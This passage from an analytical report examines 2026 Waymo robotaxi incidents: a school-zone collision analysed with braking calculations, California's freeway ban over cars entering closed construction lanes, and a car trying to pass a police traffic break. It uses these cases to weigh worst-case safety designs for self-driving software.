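The speed was legal because the limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) to the south. A car traveling at 17 mph covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, and nothing about the children or the waiting cars changed over that distance.

Waymo's own figures show how much a slightly lower speed would have helped. Under constant braking, the distance a car needs to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to at most 6 mph in the distance it had. From the same point, with the same braking, it would have stopped completely before reaching the girl if its initial speed $v$, in mph, had satisfied

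$$v^2\le 17^2-6^2=253,\qquad\text{or}\qquad v\le 15.9.$$

At 15 mph, the limit in the neighboring zone, the vehicle would have stopped well under a meter short of her. It would still have hit a child who appeared a meter closer, but at about 7 mph.

Waymo has not published what its software assumed about people hidden behind vehicles. The car was driving 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because of the queue or because it was still accelerating out of the turn. Whatever the software assumed, the car was going too fast to stop for a child who came out where this one did. Such a child was easy to foresee, because the crash happened during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). The German rule on children would have required a driver to slow down and be ready to brake. On these facts, 17 mph looks too fast for that stretch,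 but the NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its account in March 2026.

The car's fallback, emergency braking, reduced the harm but did not prevent the collision. A worst-case design for hidden pedestrians would probably have prevented it with little delay. The earlier calculation for a pedestrian half a second from the car's path gave a maximum speed of 4 m/s (9 mph). If the queue was about 35 m long, passing it at that speed would have taken 9 seconds instead of less than 5. Applying the same rule on every street lined with parked cars would cause much longer delays. Driving two kilometers would take more than eight minutes, compared with three at 25 mph. The case therefore supports a larger adversary set near a school at drop-off time much more clearly than it supports one everywhere.

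### The California freeway ban

California banned Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 over incidents in which nobody was hurt. An earlier series of incidents had already led to a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events of April to June. The later figures come from the second recall, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* and Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

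| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction; Waymo restricts freeway driving the next day |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software of its freeway-capable cars and begins returning them to freeways |
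| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents occur in closed lanes; Waymo updates the software again on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall of 4,488 cars over closed lanes |

The California Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that two incidents prompted the department's order. In one, three cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a car tried to get past a Highway Patrol traffic break on Interstate 280. The department noted that this happened after the restrictions and corrections that followed incidents in May.

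Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Burlingame incident to November 5, which would be one day before the latest software update. Even if that date is wrong, the update did not solve the problem, because three cars entered closed lanes on November 9, according to the recall filing.

Waymo must convince the department that its cars recognize hazards such as work zones and emergency vehicles and react to them safely before they may return to California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway driving in the rest of the country. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five affected operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.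 Service on city streets continued. At the start of December 2026, Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Closed lanes and the people in them

The closed-lane incidents happened mainly because the cars treated lanes as open when signs and cones marked them as closed. A better model of other drivers would not have corrected that. The failure was plainly foreseeable after April.

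According to the recall filing, the May incidents may also have happened because the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The filing does not identify those hazards. If they included vehicles in neighboring lanes, a full worst-case design could have made matters worse, because the more a planner allows for what nearby drivers might do, the more strongly it favors an empty lane behind a row of cones.

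A misread closure also leaves the car with the wrong assumptions about people. On an open freeway, a designer can reasonably leave pedestrians out of the adversary set, and UN Regulation 157 originally covered only roads where they are banned. But a closed section may have workers on foot and machines backing up. A design that always allowed for people on foot would account for the workers, but it would have to slow almost to walking pace on a freeway wherever a truck or barrier could hide someone. A less restrictive safeguard is to slow down when the car detects signs of a construction zone, as the June update was supposed to do, but this works only if the car recognizes the signs. The update also gave remote staff more ability to assist a car that had already entered a zone.

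### Police who change the rules

The traffic break on Interstate 280 had more to do with other people's behavior. In a traffic break, a patrol car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so a crew can clear debris or a crash ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls not knowing what the maneuver was when first encountering one in California, but staying behind the patrol car anyway. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked it.

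The software seems to have treated the patrol car as slow traffic to overtake, though Waymo has not explained the software's behavior. Traffic breaks are routine on California freeways, so the failure was foreseeable. The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied here. Safety ended up depending on how the police officers drove.

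A car with a full worst-case design would probably have stayed behind, even without recognizing the police, because a vehicle weaving across every lane can easily force a collision with anyone who tries to pass. The Stanford trials suggest that the same caution would also discourage the car from overtaking anyone. Treating flashing lights as a reason not to pass would give the same protection while restricting the car much less.

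Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software on November 6. Like the car in Tempe, this one apparently stopped acting on something it had already observed.

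Manual traffic control can also make predictions based on ordinary traffic law wrong. When an officer waves cross traffic through a red light, those drivers can lawfully cross. A reachable set that excludes red-light running would omit their movements unless the software had recognized the officer. A full worst-case set would include them, but it would also make the car wait at an ordinary green light whenever a vehicle on the cross street was close enough to run the red light.
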